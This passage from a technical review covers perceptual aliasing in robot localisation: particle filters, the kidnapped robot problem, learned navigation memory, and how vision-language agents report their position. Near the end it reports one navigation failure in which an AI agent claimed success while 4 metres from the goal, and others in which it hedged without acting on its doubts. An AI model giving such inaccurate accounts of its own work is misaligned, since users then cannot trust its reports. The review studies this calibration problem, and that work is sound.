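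To fix this, they divided the particles into clusters and resampled each cluster separately, so that a cluster in corridor A cannot lose its particles to one in corridor B. The program updates each cluster's probability only according to how well its particles fit the sensor readings. This version succeeded in every run on both recordings. The tests covered only nine recordings, but they show that the data contained enough information to find the right position and that ordinary resampling had discarded it.

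Simpler precautions also help. Thrun recommends resampling less often, and not at all while the robot stands still. A program can wait to resample until the weights are very uneven, since resampling particles with equal weights only adds random error. It can also draw the new particles at regular intervals through the list of weights, which keeps every particle when the weights are equal.

An overly precise sensor can also make a particle filter lose the right place. In a simulation with 1,000 particles, Thrun and colleagues got the best results with about 10% to 20% sensor noise and worse results with a nearly perfect sensor. When the sensor is very precise, the filter gives a high weight only to particles extremely close to the true pose, and there may not be any. In a building with look-alike places, a particle in the wrong corridor may then fit the sensor reading better than any in the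 right one.

An early mistake can also limit which places the robot considers later. Suppose a false alarm gives the wrong corridor 94.7% of the belief and the right one 5.3%. The right corridor then has only 5.6% as much weight as the leader, which is below the topometric study's 10% threshold, so the pose network receives photos only from the wrong corridor. It will probably return a position there, which raises the weights of the particles around that position. The system is even stricter at the start, when it places particles only in places that fit the first image at least 80% as well as the best place does. The published method has no step for adding particles elsewhere later.

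Such an error can be hard to undo in a vineyard, where neighbouring rows look alike. In *Semantic-Aware Particle Filter for Reliable Vineyard Robot Localisation* (2025), a filter without a rough GPS position often drifted into the wrong row and could not reliably recover. *Semantic Landmark Particle Filter for Robot Localisation in Vineyards* (2026) found that confusion between rows was worst while the robot turned at the end of a row, where it saw few landmarks. When landmarks came back into view, the paper's new filter discarded the particles in the wrong rows. In one experiment, standard filters jumped between rows less often than the new one but placed the robot in the right row less of the time, so a stable estimate is not necessarily correct.

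The filter also becomes falsely certain if it counts nearly identical images as independent evidence. Suppose the robot has stopped in one of the two corridors, and its image fits A slightly better than B, by 55 to 45. The reason might be that the photos of A on the map happen to have been taken in similar light, which has nothing to do with where the robot is now. If the robot started at 50:50 and processes 20 such images, the odds in favour of A become

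$$\left(\frac{55}{45}\right)^{20}\approx 55$$

or about 98%. At ten images a second, this takes two seconds. After four seconds, the belief in A is 99.97%, although the last image contains almost nothing that was not in the first.

Thrun describes a similar problem in a museum, where visitors standing in a line can look like a wall to a robot's range sensor. Each reading increases the filter's confidence that the robot is beside a wall, because the filter treats the readings as independent evidence.

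One remedy is to raise each likelihood to a power α below 1, which makes every reading count for less. With α = 1/20, the 20 images count as one, and the belief stays at 55%. But the same setting would also discount 20 different views, which could justify a belief of 98%. Thrun suggests that a robot should usually stop adding sensor readings to its belief while it is stationary. This prevents the two-second error, but driving does not make all errors independent. If the lighting makes the whole corridor look more like A, every new view has the same bias.

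### The kidnapped robot problem

In the kidnapped robot problem, as Thrun and colleagues define it, a robot that knows its position is moved somewhere else without being told. Someone might carry it to another room, or it might ride a lift while its wheels stay still. This is harder than starting without a known position, because the robot may be confident that it is somewhere else. Ordinary Monte Carlo localisation cannot recover if no particles remain near the new position, because resampling only copies existing particles and odometry moves them only as far as the wheels have turned.

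A common solution is to add particles at random poses when the images stop fitting the belief. Thrun describes a version that tracks the average likelihood of the sensor readings over a short period and a long one. At each resampling, it replaces a particle with a random pose with probability

$$\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{w_{\text{fast}}}{w_{\text{slow}}}\right)$$

where w_fast is the short-term average and w_slow the long-term one. If the long-term average is 0.60 and the short-term average falls to 0.15, about 75% of the new particles are random. In a robot soccer example, a referee moved a legged robot to another part of the field. The first marker it saw there did not trigger any random particles, because the short-term average was still high, but after several more sightings the robot found its new position.

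This alarm works only if the new place looks different from the old one. If someone carries the robot from the entrance of corridor A to the entrance of corridor B, the images still fit A. Neither average falls, so the program adds no random particles, and the robot stays confident that it is in A. The first warning comes at 6 m, when the robot doesn't see the fire door it expects from A, but if B also has its door at 6 m, there is no warning.

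Adding random particles also makes the belief less accurate when nobody has moved the robot, and Thrun treats it as a last resort. A more selective method is to add particles where the current image fits the map. *Transformer-based Monte Carlo Localization in Construction Meshes* (2026) does this with a learned place recognition network that suggests several possible positions. After resampling, the program moves five of its 1,000 particles to suggested positions. If the network suggests positions in both corridors, these particles can restore the one that the filter had dropped. Milstein and colleagues search the whole map again from time to time and add any new candidate as a cluster with a low probability. The existing clusters stay in place while the new one's probability rises or falls.

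### Descriptions from a vision-language model

*VLM-GLoc* (Agrawal and Hayes, 2026) uses a vision-language model to describe what the robot sees and a particle filter to estimate where it is. For each object, the model writes a short description of details such as colour, material and any visible text. A "cabinet" might become a yellow metal cabinet for flammable materials, with warning labels. The model also labels each object as permanent, movable or temporary, and gives each detection a confidence score. The program drops temporary objects, such as people, and detections with a confidence below 0.3.

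To build the map, the program divides the floor into a grid of positions half a metre apart, with several headings at each. For each pose (a position and a heading), it works out which objects would be visible and combines their descriptions into one text. A small language network converts the text into 384 numbers, the pose's descriptor. When the robot starts, the program computes a descriptor for the current image in the same way, finds the poses with the most similar descriptors and places some of the particles near them. The other particles stay spread over the map.

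From then on, the program updates each particle's weight w using two likelihoods:

$$w_t\propto w_{t-1}\,L_{\text{sem}}^{\alpha}\,L_{\text{range}}^{\beta}$$

L_sem measures how well the current description matches the one expected at the particle's pose. L_range measures how well the distances to nearby surfaces match the map. The exponents α and β control how much each affects the particle's weight. Until the cloud converges, α is 1 and β is 0, so only the descriptions count. This stops the filter from settling in a wrong aisle whose shelves are the same distance apart as those in the right one. The cloud counts as converged when the particles' median distance from its centre is below 3 m. In the grocery store, β then rises to 0.10. In the lab, it stays at 0, and the program uses lidar, a laser range sensor, only to re-rank the candidate poses.

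Agrawal and Hayes tested VLM-GLoc with a four-legged robot in a lab of about 340 square metres and with a phone in a slightly smaller grocery store. The lab had repeated cubicles, desks and doors, and the store had parallel aisles. Using 20 test recordings from each building, they compared VLM-GLoc with two other particle filters. One used only distances and odometry, and the other used object categories such as "chair" or "rice". In the table, "found" means that the estimate came within 0.7 m and 45 degrees of the true pose before the last 5% of the recording, and "kept" means that it then stayed within those limits until the end.

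| Method | Lab: found | Lab: kept | Store: found | Store: kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Distances only | 4% | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Object categories | 10% | 0% | 30% | 25% |
| VLM-GLoc | 74% | 46% | 70% | 65% |

The lab result is more impressive because the test came a month after the mapping, and people had moved furniture and equipment in the meantime. The store recordings came from the same day as the map. With 20 recordings in each building, the exact percentages are uncertain, but the lead over the other methods is large. The category filter probably did poorly in the lab because most cubicles contain the same kinds of objects, though details such as the colour of a cushion or the words on a sign can still distinguish them.

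The store results also show aliasing between opposite directions. When Agrawal and Hayes ignored the heading and checked only the position, VLM-GLoc's success rate rose from 70% to 85%, so in some of the failed recordings it had estimated the position correctly but the heading wrongly. They attribute this to mirrored views in parallel aisles.

These tests measure accuracy, not confidence. An estimate that passes close to the true pose by luck counts as "found", even if the belief is spread over several aisles. In the lab, the system found the position 74% of the time but also stayed within the limits only 46% of the time. Some of these lapses were small, and the 46% rises to 60% if only the average error has to stay within the limits.

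The method for calculating L_sem could also produce false certainty from repeated images. The formula is

$$L_{\text{sem}}=\exp(\tau\cos\theta)$$

where cos θ is the similarity between the two descriptions and τ is 10 in the grocery store. If one aisle has a similarity of 0.80 and another 0.78, the likelihood ratio is e^0.2 = 1.22, or 55:45. This is the same preference as in the earlier example, so 20 similar descriptions from a stationary phone would raise it to about 98%. The system processes a description only every fifth frame, which slows the effect but does not remove it.

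The model also needed an average of 23 seconds to describe each image in the lab and 5 seconds in the store, and the robot has to rely on odometry and range measurements in between. Agrawal and Hayes add that accuracy falls in places with little to describe. When the match with the map gets worse, the system has difficulty distinguishing between a changed scene, a view without useful features and particles in the wrong place. Only the last calls for a new search of the whole map.

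### Several clusters, one reported position

Even a filter that tracks several possible positions often reports only one. Agrawal and Hayes group the particles into clusters and report only the position of the heaviest cluster. They argue that a robot should report one coherent position because averaging positions in two aisles could place it inside a shelf. The topometric system also reports the average position within its leading cluster.

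*Kilometer-Scale GNSS-Denied UAV Navigation via Heightmap Gradients* (2025) describes a drone that compares the terrain below it with a height map. Its particles often formed several clusters, partly because of perceptual aliasing. The program took the centre of the largest cluster as the drone's position and calculated the direction to the next waypoint from there. If two clusters are almost the same size, a small change can make the reported position jump from one to the other. In Milstein and colleagues' simulation of a symmetrical building, the filter correctly kept four positions at nearly equal probability, but the most probable of the four changed repeatedly.

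All these systems report the same position whether the leading cluster holds 51% of the weight or 99%, even though the program has the weight of every cluster.

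## Navigation agents that learn their own memory

In the systems described so far, a programmer decided what to store, such as photos, a floor plan or a set of particles. A navigation agent trained end to end is a single network that takes in observations and outputs actions such as "forward" or "turn left". It usually learns by reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions and training adjusts the network to earn more reward. Unlike a particle filter, it has no explicit belief about its position, so it must rely on its learned memory to distinguish between two places that look alike.

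### One value for two places

Whitehead and Ballard studied an agent with no memory. In their formal model, the world is in a state s and the agent's sensors are in a configuration c, such as pointing at a particular object. The part of the agent that makes decisions receives only an internal state, P(s, c). Different world states can produce the same internal state, and one world state can produce several internal states, depending on where the agent looks.

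The agent learns by Q-learning, which estimates how much future reward each action a will bring in each state s. After every step it updates its estimate:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\bigl[r+\gamma V(s')-Q(s,a)\bigr]$$

Here r is the reward, s′ is the new state, V(s′) is the agent's current estimate of that state's value, and α is the learning rate. The discount γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The rule assumes the current state is enough to predict what comes next, and aliasing breaks that assumption.

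In Whitehead and Ballard's example, an agent can move left or right along a row of seven places, numbered 0 to 6. The goal at the right-hand end is worth 5,000, and γ is 0.8. Places 2 and 5 look the same, so the agent has one value estimate for both. The table compares the true values with the estimates that the rule would reach if the agent always moved right.

| Place | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
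|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| True value | 1,311 | 1,638 | 2,048 | 2,560 | 3,200 | 4,000 | 5,000 |
| Learned estimate | 1,720 | 2,151 | 2,688 | 1,720 | 2,151 | 2,688 | 5,000 |

At place 3, moving right leads to an estimate of 2,151 and moving left leads to 2,688. The agent therefore learns to move left, as if place 5 were there, but it arrives at place 2. Once it stops reaching place 5, the shared estimate falls and moving right looks better again, until new visits to place 5 raise the estimate. In Whitehead and Ballard's analysis, an agent that starts with the best policy abandons it, then keeps switching policies without settling on one.

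Moving right is correct in both places, so they would not count as aliased under Chrisman's narrower definition. Learning still fails because the places are at different distances from the goal. The shared estimate of 2,688 is close to the true value of place 3, and nothing about it shows that it averages two places.

Whitehead and Ballard's remedy lets the agent look around before it acts. After each move, the agent shifts its attention four times and collects up to five internal states for the same situation. It then chooses the internal state and action with the highest estimated value, a pair they call the lion. If the lion's estimate is higher than the reward the agent then gets plus the estimated value of the next state, the agent resets that estimate to zero. In a world without randomness, an internal state that stands for several places of different value will eventually be overestimated,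 so the agent learns to rely on other views.

They tested this on simulated piles of four blocks, where the agent earned a reward for picking up the one green block. If its attention was on another block, it could not tell how many blocks lay on top of the green one. At first, it almost always failed to pick up the green block within the limit of 30 actions. After 1,000 piles, it had learned to look at the green block and failed on fewer than 5% of piles. It then needed just under 12 actions on average, about 25% more than the optimum.

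The method requires a world with almost no randomness, because a single unlucky outcome can wipe out a good estimate. It also requires every situation to have at least one view that identifies it. Whitehead and Ballard give the example of a bus driver who hears the bell and has to remember it until the next stop, which their agent could not do. Two identical corridors present the same problem, since looking around inside one does not reveal which one it is. McCallum notes in *Instance-Based State Identification for Reinforcement Learning* that the algorithm handles ambiguous states by avoiding them, so it needs a route to the goal that never passes through one.

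### Splitting a state by what happens next

Chrisman proposed giving the agent a second component, a probabilistic model that predicts observations and keeps track of things out of sight. The agent learns this model from experience, including which distinctions matter. According to McCallum, the method splits the model's states after analysing statistics from many steps. Suppose the agent has one state for "beige corridor", and moving forward from it leads sometimes to a fire door and sometimes to a lift. If what the agent saw earlier predicts which one it will find, splitting the state in two will improve the model's predictions.

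Chrisman tested the method on a simulated spacecraft that had to dock. Some sensors gave wrong readings 30% of the time, and some actions failed as often as 70% of the time. The agent took almost 8,000 steps to learn the task.

McCallum's own method, Nearest Sequence Memory, learned a good but not quite optimal docking policy in under 1,000 steps. It stores every action, observation and reward in one chain. To choose an action, it finds the earlier moments with the longest run of preceding steps that match the most recent ones, then averages the values recorded there. Two corridors with the same view get different values if the agent reached them by different routes. If the routes also look the same, the method averages values from both corridors. McCallum notes that when the matched values differ widely, the method cannot distinguish noise from a real difference between situations.

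### Belief in a recurrent network's hidden state

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from one step to the next. It updates them using its last action a and the new observation o:

$$h_t=u(h_{t-1},a_{t-1},o_t)$$

A Bayes filter likewise updates its belief from the old belief, the last movement and the new observation. That belief contains everything from the past that matters for choosing the best action. A recurrent network trained only to earn reward may therefore learn to compute something like a belief, though nobody specifies what the numbers in its hidden state should mean.

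Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, tested whether a recurrent network's hidden state comes to carry information about the correct belief. They trained five types of recurrent network by Q-learning in small simulated worlds where they could calculate or closely approximate that belief. They then estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief, which measures in bits how much one reveals about the other.

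One world was a T-shaped maze with a corridor 50 steps long. The first observation shows which way to turn at the far end, so the agent has to remember it down the whole corridor. The maze has 102 possible combinations of position and layout, and telling them apart takes log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits, and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum reward. LSTMs, a widely used type of recurrent network, struggled with the task and had much less information about the belief.

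The correct belief in this maze is always certain, because the agent sees the clue at the start and its moves never fail. The 6.5 bits show that a network can remember where it is, but not that it can represent doubt. Two other tests are closer to aliasing. In one, 30% of the moves in the maze went in a random direction, and the best agents had at least 4.5 bits. In the other, an agent on a mountain sensed only its approximate altitude, which is the same at many places, and did not know which way it was facing. Its reward rose sharply as the mutual information increased from 2.5 to 4.5 bits. Reward and information both increase during training, so this correlation (0.60) does not prove that a better belief caused the higher reward.

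Lambrechts and colleagues also added variables that had no effect on the reward. During training, the hidden state came to contain more information about the useful variables and less about the useless ones, and this continued long after the agent had found the best policy. This is a serious problem for an agent that may have to report its position. If a cleaning robot earns the same reward in corridor A as in corridor B, training gives it no reason to remember which one it entered, even if it passed a clear sign on the way in. If someone later asks where it is, the answer may no longer be in its memory. In these tests, however, the networks still held some information about the useless variables at the end.

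### Memory without vision

An agent that cannot see has no way to tell places apart by their appearance. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained such agents in virtual copies of real houses. The agent received the coordinates of a goal, and a motion sensor measured how far it had moved and turned since the start. It had no camera or collision sensor. Its network was an LSTM with no built-in map.

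The blind agent stopped within 0.2 metres of the goal in 95.1% of attempts in houses it had never visited. An agent with a depth camera, trained on a larger dataset, succeeded in 94.0%. The blind agent's routes were less direct, with an efficiency score of 62.9% against 83.0%. When Wijmans and colleagues limited its memory to the current step, it almost never succeeded. Its performance improved as they lengthened the memory, up to about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel on average.

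The researchers then tested what information the memory held. A simple classifier reading the memory's hidden state could tell with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision, and with 96% accuracy using only 10 of the 3,072 numbers. The researchers could also decode maps of the house's free space from the memory, though the agent tended to forget detours that did not help it reach the goal.

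After one agent had travelled from a start to a goal, they also transplanted its memory into a second agent, which attempted the same journey. The second agent did far better than it would have without the transplant, and it took shortcuts past the first agent's dead ends. This shows that the agent's own network can use what the memory contains, whereas the classifier shows only that information about collisions is present there.

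The motion sensor gave these agents their position relative to the start, so they were never unsure of it, but they had to remember where the walls were. The experiment therefore shows that a learned memory can hold a useful map, but not that it can track two candidate positions at once.

### How far back a transformer can look

A transformer can look up earlier observations directly instead of compressing the past into one hidden state. The observations must still be in its context window, which is the recent input it can read. If a robot saw a sign for corridor A 100 steps ago, a transformer with a window of 128 steps can still use the sign. After another 50 steps, the sign is outside the window, and the transformer can use it only if something else has carried the information forward.

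Tirmazi (2026), in *Context Compaction for World Models*, measured this limit in small transformers that predict what an observer will see next in a grid of 64 randomly generated rooms. These world models only predict observations, but they have to remember places in the same way navigation agents do. A model with a window of 128 steps could not reproduce a room the observer had last visited 262 steps earlier. A separate program extended the model's reach up to four times beyond the window, without retraining, by choosing which earlier steps to show it.

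A correct prediction might come from general knowledge of what rooms look like, or from clues in the last few frames. Tirmazi therefore scored each revisit twice, once with the real history and once with everything before the five most recent steps replaced by steps from a different world. If the model predicts the room equally well either way, it is not using its memory of the first visit.

### Several hidden copies of one view

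*Clone-structured graphs* extend Chrisman's idea of splitting states. Suppose an agent sometimes sees the sequence A, C, E and at other times B, C, D. A model with a single state for C doesn't record whether the agent came from A or B, so it also predicts A, C, D. With two copies of C, one reached from A and the other from B, the model predicts both sequences correctly.

George, Rikhye and colleagues (2021), in *Clone-structured graph representations enable flexible learning and vicarious evaluation of cognitive maps*, give each observation a fixed supply of such copies, or clones. The agent always knows which observation it has received, but has to infer which clone it is in. For observations x, actions a and clones z, the model's probability for a whole journey is

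$$P(x_{1:N},a_{1:N-1})=\sum_{z_1\in C(x_1)}\cdots\sum_{z_N\in C(x_N)}P(z_1)\prod_{n=1}^{N-1}P(z_{n+1},a_n\mid z_n)$$

C(x) is the set of clones for observation x. Training adjusts the probabilities of moving between clones to make the journeys the agent made as likely as possible, and needs no reward or information about true positions.

In one test, a room had 48 locations but only four different observations, so each observation matched 12 locations on average. After a random walk of 50,000 steps, the model had recovered the room's layout, apart from a few redundant clones. It also learned a room of 6 by 8 locations where only the places near the walls looked distinctive. In a larger room of 9 by 11, it could not tell some locations in the middle apart.

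Another test used two overlapping rooms, one of which also contained a patch identical to the overlap. The model learned from separate walks through each room, joined them into one map and put the extra patch in the right place. When an agent started inside the overlap, clones for both the overlap and the identical patch stayed active until the agent stepped outside, which immediately resolved the ambiguity. The strength of each clone's activity represents its probability, so another program can read the agent's belief about its position directly from the learned memory, even when that belief has several peaks.

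However, the model learns its own map, and it may merge places that are physically separate. If nothing the agent saw or did ever revealed whether it was in corridor A or B, even on the way out, one set of clones would explain its journeys as well as two sets would. The agent could then be 100% sure of being in "the corridor" without any sign that the building has two. A particle filter working from a floor plan would start with both corridors.

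*Learning dynamic cognitive map with autonomous navigation* compares clone-structured graphs with a model that also adds places it predicts but has not yet visited. The test environments have 7 to 23 connected rooms with repeated observations. One test is a version of the kidnapped robot problem.

### Two identical rooms and a sense of movement

Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Self-motion as a structural prior*, tested a learned memory in a Minecraft world with two visually identical rooms. The rooms partly overlapped, and two doors in the shared area led to different rooms. Their network takes a sequence of ten images and predicts the next one. During training, it also has to predict a position supplied by a second network, which adds up the agent's movements from the start of the sequence. The quantity to minimise is

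$$L=L_{\text{img}}+\lambda L_{\text{geo}}$$

L_img is the error in the predicted images, L_geo is the mismatch between the two networks' positions, and λ sets how much the mismatch counts. The second network had already learned from simulated rat movements and stayed fixed during training. After training, the main network works from images alone and no longer needs the second network.

This network had 41.8% less error in predicting the next image and 14.1% less error in position than a network trained only on images. If two rooms are identical, the next image is usually the same in both, so a network can predict it perfectly without knowing which room it is in. Simply supplying the agent's velocity cut image error by 43.0%, slightly more than the full method, but did not consistently improve position estimates across the three simulated worlds. The full method reduced position error in all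 three, by 14.1%, 5.1% and 16.0%.

The position error also does not show what the memory contains. Yu and colleagues measured the error by training another network to predict a single pair of coordinates from the hidden state. If the hidden state represented both rooms equally, that network would still have to give one position, which might lie between them. A drop in average error does not show how often the system confused the rooms, or whether it had any internal sign of doubt when it did. Some of the remaining error may be unavoidable, because ten images taken entirely inside one room could equally have come from the other.

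The researchers also tried the method on a four-legged robot that had to identify the nearest of several landmarks and walk to it. It succeeded in nine of ten trials, compared with four for the version without the motion constraint. In every failure, the robot mistook the second-closest landmark for the closest. Ten trials are too few for a precise success rate, but the errors are the kind that visual similarity would cause.

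### What the agent could report

Suppose an agent's memory correctly represents a 50:50 chance of being in corridor A or corridor B, and the way to the goal is straight ahead in both. The agent outputs "forward" with a probability of 99%. That figure is its confidence in the action, and reading it as confidence in its position would greatly overstate how sure the agent is of where it is. The same misreading can also understate the agent's certainty. An agent in a lobby it recognises with certainty might choose left or right with equal probability because both routes are equally short.

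A probe, which is a separate network trained to read the agent's memory, could recover the 50:50 split, but that would not necessarily show that the agent had computed it. If the memory simply stored every image, a powerful probe could compute the belief from those images. The collision classifier in Wijmans and colleagues' study is better evidence of what the agent computed, because it only takes a weighted sum of numbers from the hidden state. Lambrechts and colleagues used mutual information, which sets no limit on how complicated the decoding may be.

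To test whether the agent uses the information, a researcher has to change the memory and see if the agent's behaviour changes. The memory transplant tested this in blind agents, and Tirmazi tested it in world models by replacing the history. In the two corridors, a researcher could give an agent that had entered A the memory of one that had entered B, leaving the view unchanged. If the agent then turned the other way at the end of the corridor, its choice would depend on the remembered difference. If it did not, the memory might still hold the difference without affecting that decision.

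Neither test gives the agent a way to report its uncertainty. For that, it needs an extra output, trained on examples with known positions to assign a probability to each place. When the memory does not separate two places, this output will repeat their proportions in the training examples, as the pose networks described earlier do. It can also be inconsistent with the agent's behaviour, giving 50:50 while the agent acts as if it were in A. And it cannot recover details that reward-driven training has removed from the memory. To improve performance, Lambrechts and colleagues suggest training the network to keep more information about the belief as well as to earn reward. This might also preserve the information this output needs, provided that the belief includes which corridor the agent is in.

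Another approach is to build the uncertainty into the memory. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) replaces the usual hidden state of a recurrent network with two parts,

$$b_t=(\mu_t,\Sigma_t)$$

where μ represents what the agent believes and Σ how uncertain it is. The part of the network that chooses actions reads both, so the uncertainty can affect behaviour as well as being available to other programs. But if μ were a position in the building, it would fall between two look-alike spots, as it did for a pose network with a single bell curve. The network is free to learn some other code for μ, which might represent both spots, but a user would then need a probe to read it.

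## What vision-language agents say about where they are

A vision-language agent is a vision-language model that chooses a robot's actions and can describe its situation in words. A user can ask it where it is, so it needs no extra output to report its position. The answer is useful only if the agent detects when its evidence fits more than one place and its stated confidence reflects this.

### Asking a model for its map

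Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, tested whether models can identify gaps in their information about a building. They generated 100 layouts, each with three connected rooms and 12 objects. The agent could turn, look around, walk to any object in view and decide when to stop exploring. It received either images or short descriptions of each object's rough direction and distance, then answered questions about the layout. With images, the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 57.3%, compared with 96.4% for people. With descriptions, it scored 81.5%.

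At each step, Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to map every object they had seen, and used the maps to work out where each model placed itself. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 64.7 out of 100 for its own position and 93.3 for its heading, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 73.9 and 98.8. The researchers consider it a bigger problem that the models often recorded an object's position correctly and later overwrote it with a wrong one. The final maps scored only 32.2 for GPT-5.2 and 52.1 for Gemini 3 Pro.

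In another probe, the model was given an empty plan with marked points and had to pick the ones it had not yet seen. The F1 score falls if the model picks points it has seen or misses points it hasn't. With images, GPT-5.2 scored 53.7 and Gemini 3 Pro 70.2. GPT-5.2 tended to rush to each new door, leave rooms half explored and stop early.

Knowing which areas are unseen is different from knowing that two places look the same. An agent in corridor B could correctly mark the rest of the floor as unexplored and still be sure that it was in corridor A. The version with descriptions comes closer to aliasing, because a rough direction and distance can fit several positions. Zhang and colleagues measure how much of this ambiguity the agent has removed with

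$$E=1-\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 C_i}{N\log_2 M}$$

where N is the number of objects, M is the number of positions each could have at the start, and C_i is the number that still fit object i. Suppose each of 12 objects could be in any of 108 positions. If the agent has located 11 of them exactly and narrowed the last to two positions, E is 0.988. An almost perfect score can therefore hide a 50:50 split about one object.

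The agent could also request the exact coordinates of any object in view, an action meant to resolve such ambiguity. All the models used it rarely, possibly because it took twice as much effort as looking around, but none of them removed all the uncertainty by other means.

The models were also slow to update their beliefs. After the agent had explored, the researchers moved or turned four objects and sent it back to find the changes. When given images, GPT-5.2 still reported the old direction for 68.9% of the objects that had turned, and Gemini 3 Pro did so for 51.1%. When given descriptions, both models did so for less than 8%. A robot that someone has carried from corridor A to corridor B has to revise its belief about its own position in a similar way, with less evidence.

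Asking the models to write a map before answering questions slightly lowered their scores, while giving them the true map raised the scores to about 95%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have more information about the layout than their written maps contain.

### Locating the wearer of a camera

*SAW-Bench* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 786 videos recorded with smart glasses, using 2,071 multiple-choice questions about the wearer's position, route and surroundings. The best of the 23 models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 53.89%, while people scored 91.55%.

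About 200 of the questions ask where in the scene the wearer is, such as in a corner or at the centre. People got 94% of these right, and the best model, Qwen2.5-VL 32B, got 53%. Random guessing would give 34%. Access to the video raised GPT-5.2's score only from 38% to 45.5%. Models also tended to mistake head turns for walking. An agent that does this will misjudge how far it has gone, and it needs that distance to tell look-alike places apart by moving.

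The SAW-Bench score counts correct answers, so it does not show whether a model was less confident when it guessed. Both benchmarks tested models from 2025, and newer models navigate much better.

### One camera and four actions

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Agents Take Control*, gave 14 models a single forward-facing camera and four actions: move forward 25 cm, turn left 15 degrees, turn right 15 degrees and stop. The models had no map, depth sensor or position estimate, and the researchers did not train them for the task. In the main test, R2R-CE, the agent must follow a written route through a 3D scan of a real building and stop within 3 metres of the endpoint.

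Claude Fable 5.1 succeeded in 83.0% of attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 82.3%, averaged over three runs of the same 100 routes. A human tester with the same controls succeeded in 94%. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 46.0% and the newer GPT-6 Astra in 75.7%, so results from older models go out of date quickly. On another route-following test, GPT-6 Astra beat the human tester 89% to 83%.

Opus 5.5 reached a success rate of 88.0% when the researchers added two sets of optional tools. One set suggests nearby points to walk to, and the other uses SLAM, which builds a map while estimating the robot's position on it. The suggested points alone raised the success rate to 85.7%, but the SLAM tools alone raised it only to 82.7%. In a single run with only the SLAM tools, Fable 5.1's success rate fell to 79%.

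The SLAM tool gives one position and heading, measured from the robot's starting point, and a warning if it has lost track. The agent therefore cannot learn from this output which of two identical corridors the robot started in, or whether a second place fits the evidence equally well.

Without SLAM, the agent also had no reliable information about its own movement. After each command, the software reported that the robot had completed all the requested steps, even if a wall had blocked it. This happened in ten of the 18 failures that Zhou and colleagues examined. In one, the agent faced the same doorway from step 87 to step 191 while the software reported that every forward move had succeeded.

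### What the agent said when it failed

The 18 failures come from one run of Opus 5.5 on the 100 R2R-CE routes. The instructions did not require the agent to state its confidence, but it usually expressed some doubt in its closing message.

| Closing message | Failures | Final distance from the goal |
|---|---:|---:|
| Could not confirm that it had arrived | 15 | 3.0 to 34.1 m |
| Said it had not reached the goal | 2 | 14.2 m and 18.5 m |
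| Claimed success | 1 | 4.0 m |

Some of the doubts were specific enough for a user to know what to check. One message read, "I never actually saw a bathroom, so I'm not sure I reached the goal". But the agent hedged both when it was 3 cm outside the 3-metre limit and when it was 34 metres from the goal.

The agent rarely acted on its doubts. It turned back in only three of the 18 failures, although the correct alternative had been in view in 14 of them. On one route, it wrote that it might have gone too far, kept going and stopped beside the wrong fire extinguisher. All 18 attempts ended because the agent chose to stop, and in seven it had used fewer than 100 of its 500 allowed steps.

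*POINav* (2026), a benchmark for finding the right entrance at the end of a journey, describes a similar pattern. Once an agent turned towards the wrong door, later views reinforced that choice and made the agent less likely to correct it.

### How much of this is place confusion

Eleven of the 18 failures, including six in a palace museum, were in three buildings with repeated architecture. This suggests that look-alike rooms may have contributed, but the failure analysis does not give the number of the 100 routes that were in those buildings. If 30 were, the failure rate was 37% there and 10% elsewhere, but if 61 were, the rate was 18% in both.

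Zhou and colleagues attribute the failures mostly to wrong targets and routes. In seven failures, the agent chose the wrong object or turning. In five, it followed roughly the right route but stopped in the wrong place. In four, it searched ever more widely without finding the goal, and in two, an obstacle blocked it. An agent can correctly identify the room it is in and still misinterpret "the leftmost door". However, a few cases look as if the agent mistook one place for another. On one route, it passed within 3 metres of the goal and went on to the doorway of the next red room.

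These explanations also come from a model, a separate copy of Opus 5.5 that read the logs. A second pass checked its diagnoses against the images, changed the category of two failures, and refined the explanation of the other 16. No person independently checked the results.

The agent failed on nine of the 18 routes in all three runs. If it made the same mistake each time, a user who trusted it whenever three runs agreed might miss many errors.

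Confusion between look-alikes is clearer in Zhou and colleagues' 31 trials with a four-legged robot controlled by Claude Fable 5. When asked to find the chair with a controller on it, the robot went to a similar chair. In another trial, it had to return to a chair it had passed, but stopped at the wrong one. When it had to turn after passing two white pillars, it lost count and turned after the third. In another trial, it stopped at a monitor cart after a half-turn and reported the cart as the robot arm it was looking for. The researchers chose these tasks by hand, so the trials illustrate errors but don't measure how often they occur.

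### When a hedge is informative

Zhou and colleagues conclude that the agent's stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether it succeeded. Their figures cannot establish this, because they cover only the failures. Hedging is evidence of failure only if the agent hedges less often when it succeeds, and Zhou and colleagues do not report how often it hedged in the 82 successes.

The table shows why that rate matters. The 17 failures with a hedge or an admission are real, but the counts of hedged successes are invented.

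| Successes with a hedge (invented) | Failure rate after a hedge or admission | Failure rate after a claim of success |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 8 of 82 | 17 of 25 (68%) | 1 of 75 (1%) |
| 41 of 82 | 17 of 58 (29%) | 1 of 42 (2%) |
| 77 of 82 | 17 of 94 (18%) | 1 of 6 (17%) |

All three rows are consistent with the same 18 failures. In the first row, a user should check the agent's position whenever it hedges. In the middle row, a hedge is only weak evidence of failure, but the user can trust a claim of success. In the last row, the agent hedges almost every time, so its closing message gives the user no information beyond the overall failure rate of 18%.

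### Confidence that ignores the reasoning

A user can also ask a model to state its confidence as a number, which researchers call verbalised confidence. In *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested whether this number depends on the reasoning that comes before it. They compared Qwen3-VL-4B, a small vision-language model, with a version trained for better calibration. Both models describe an image, reason to an answer and rate their confidence from 0 to 10.

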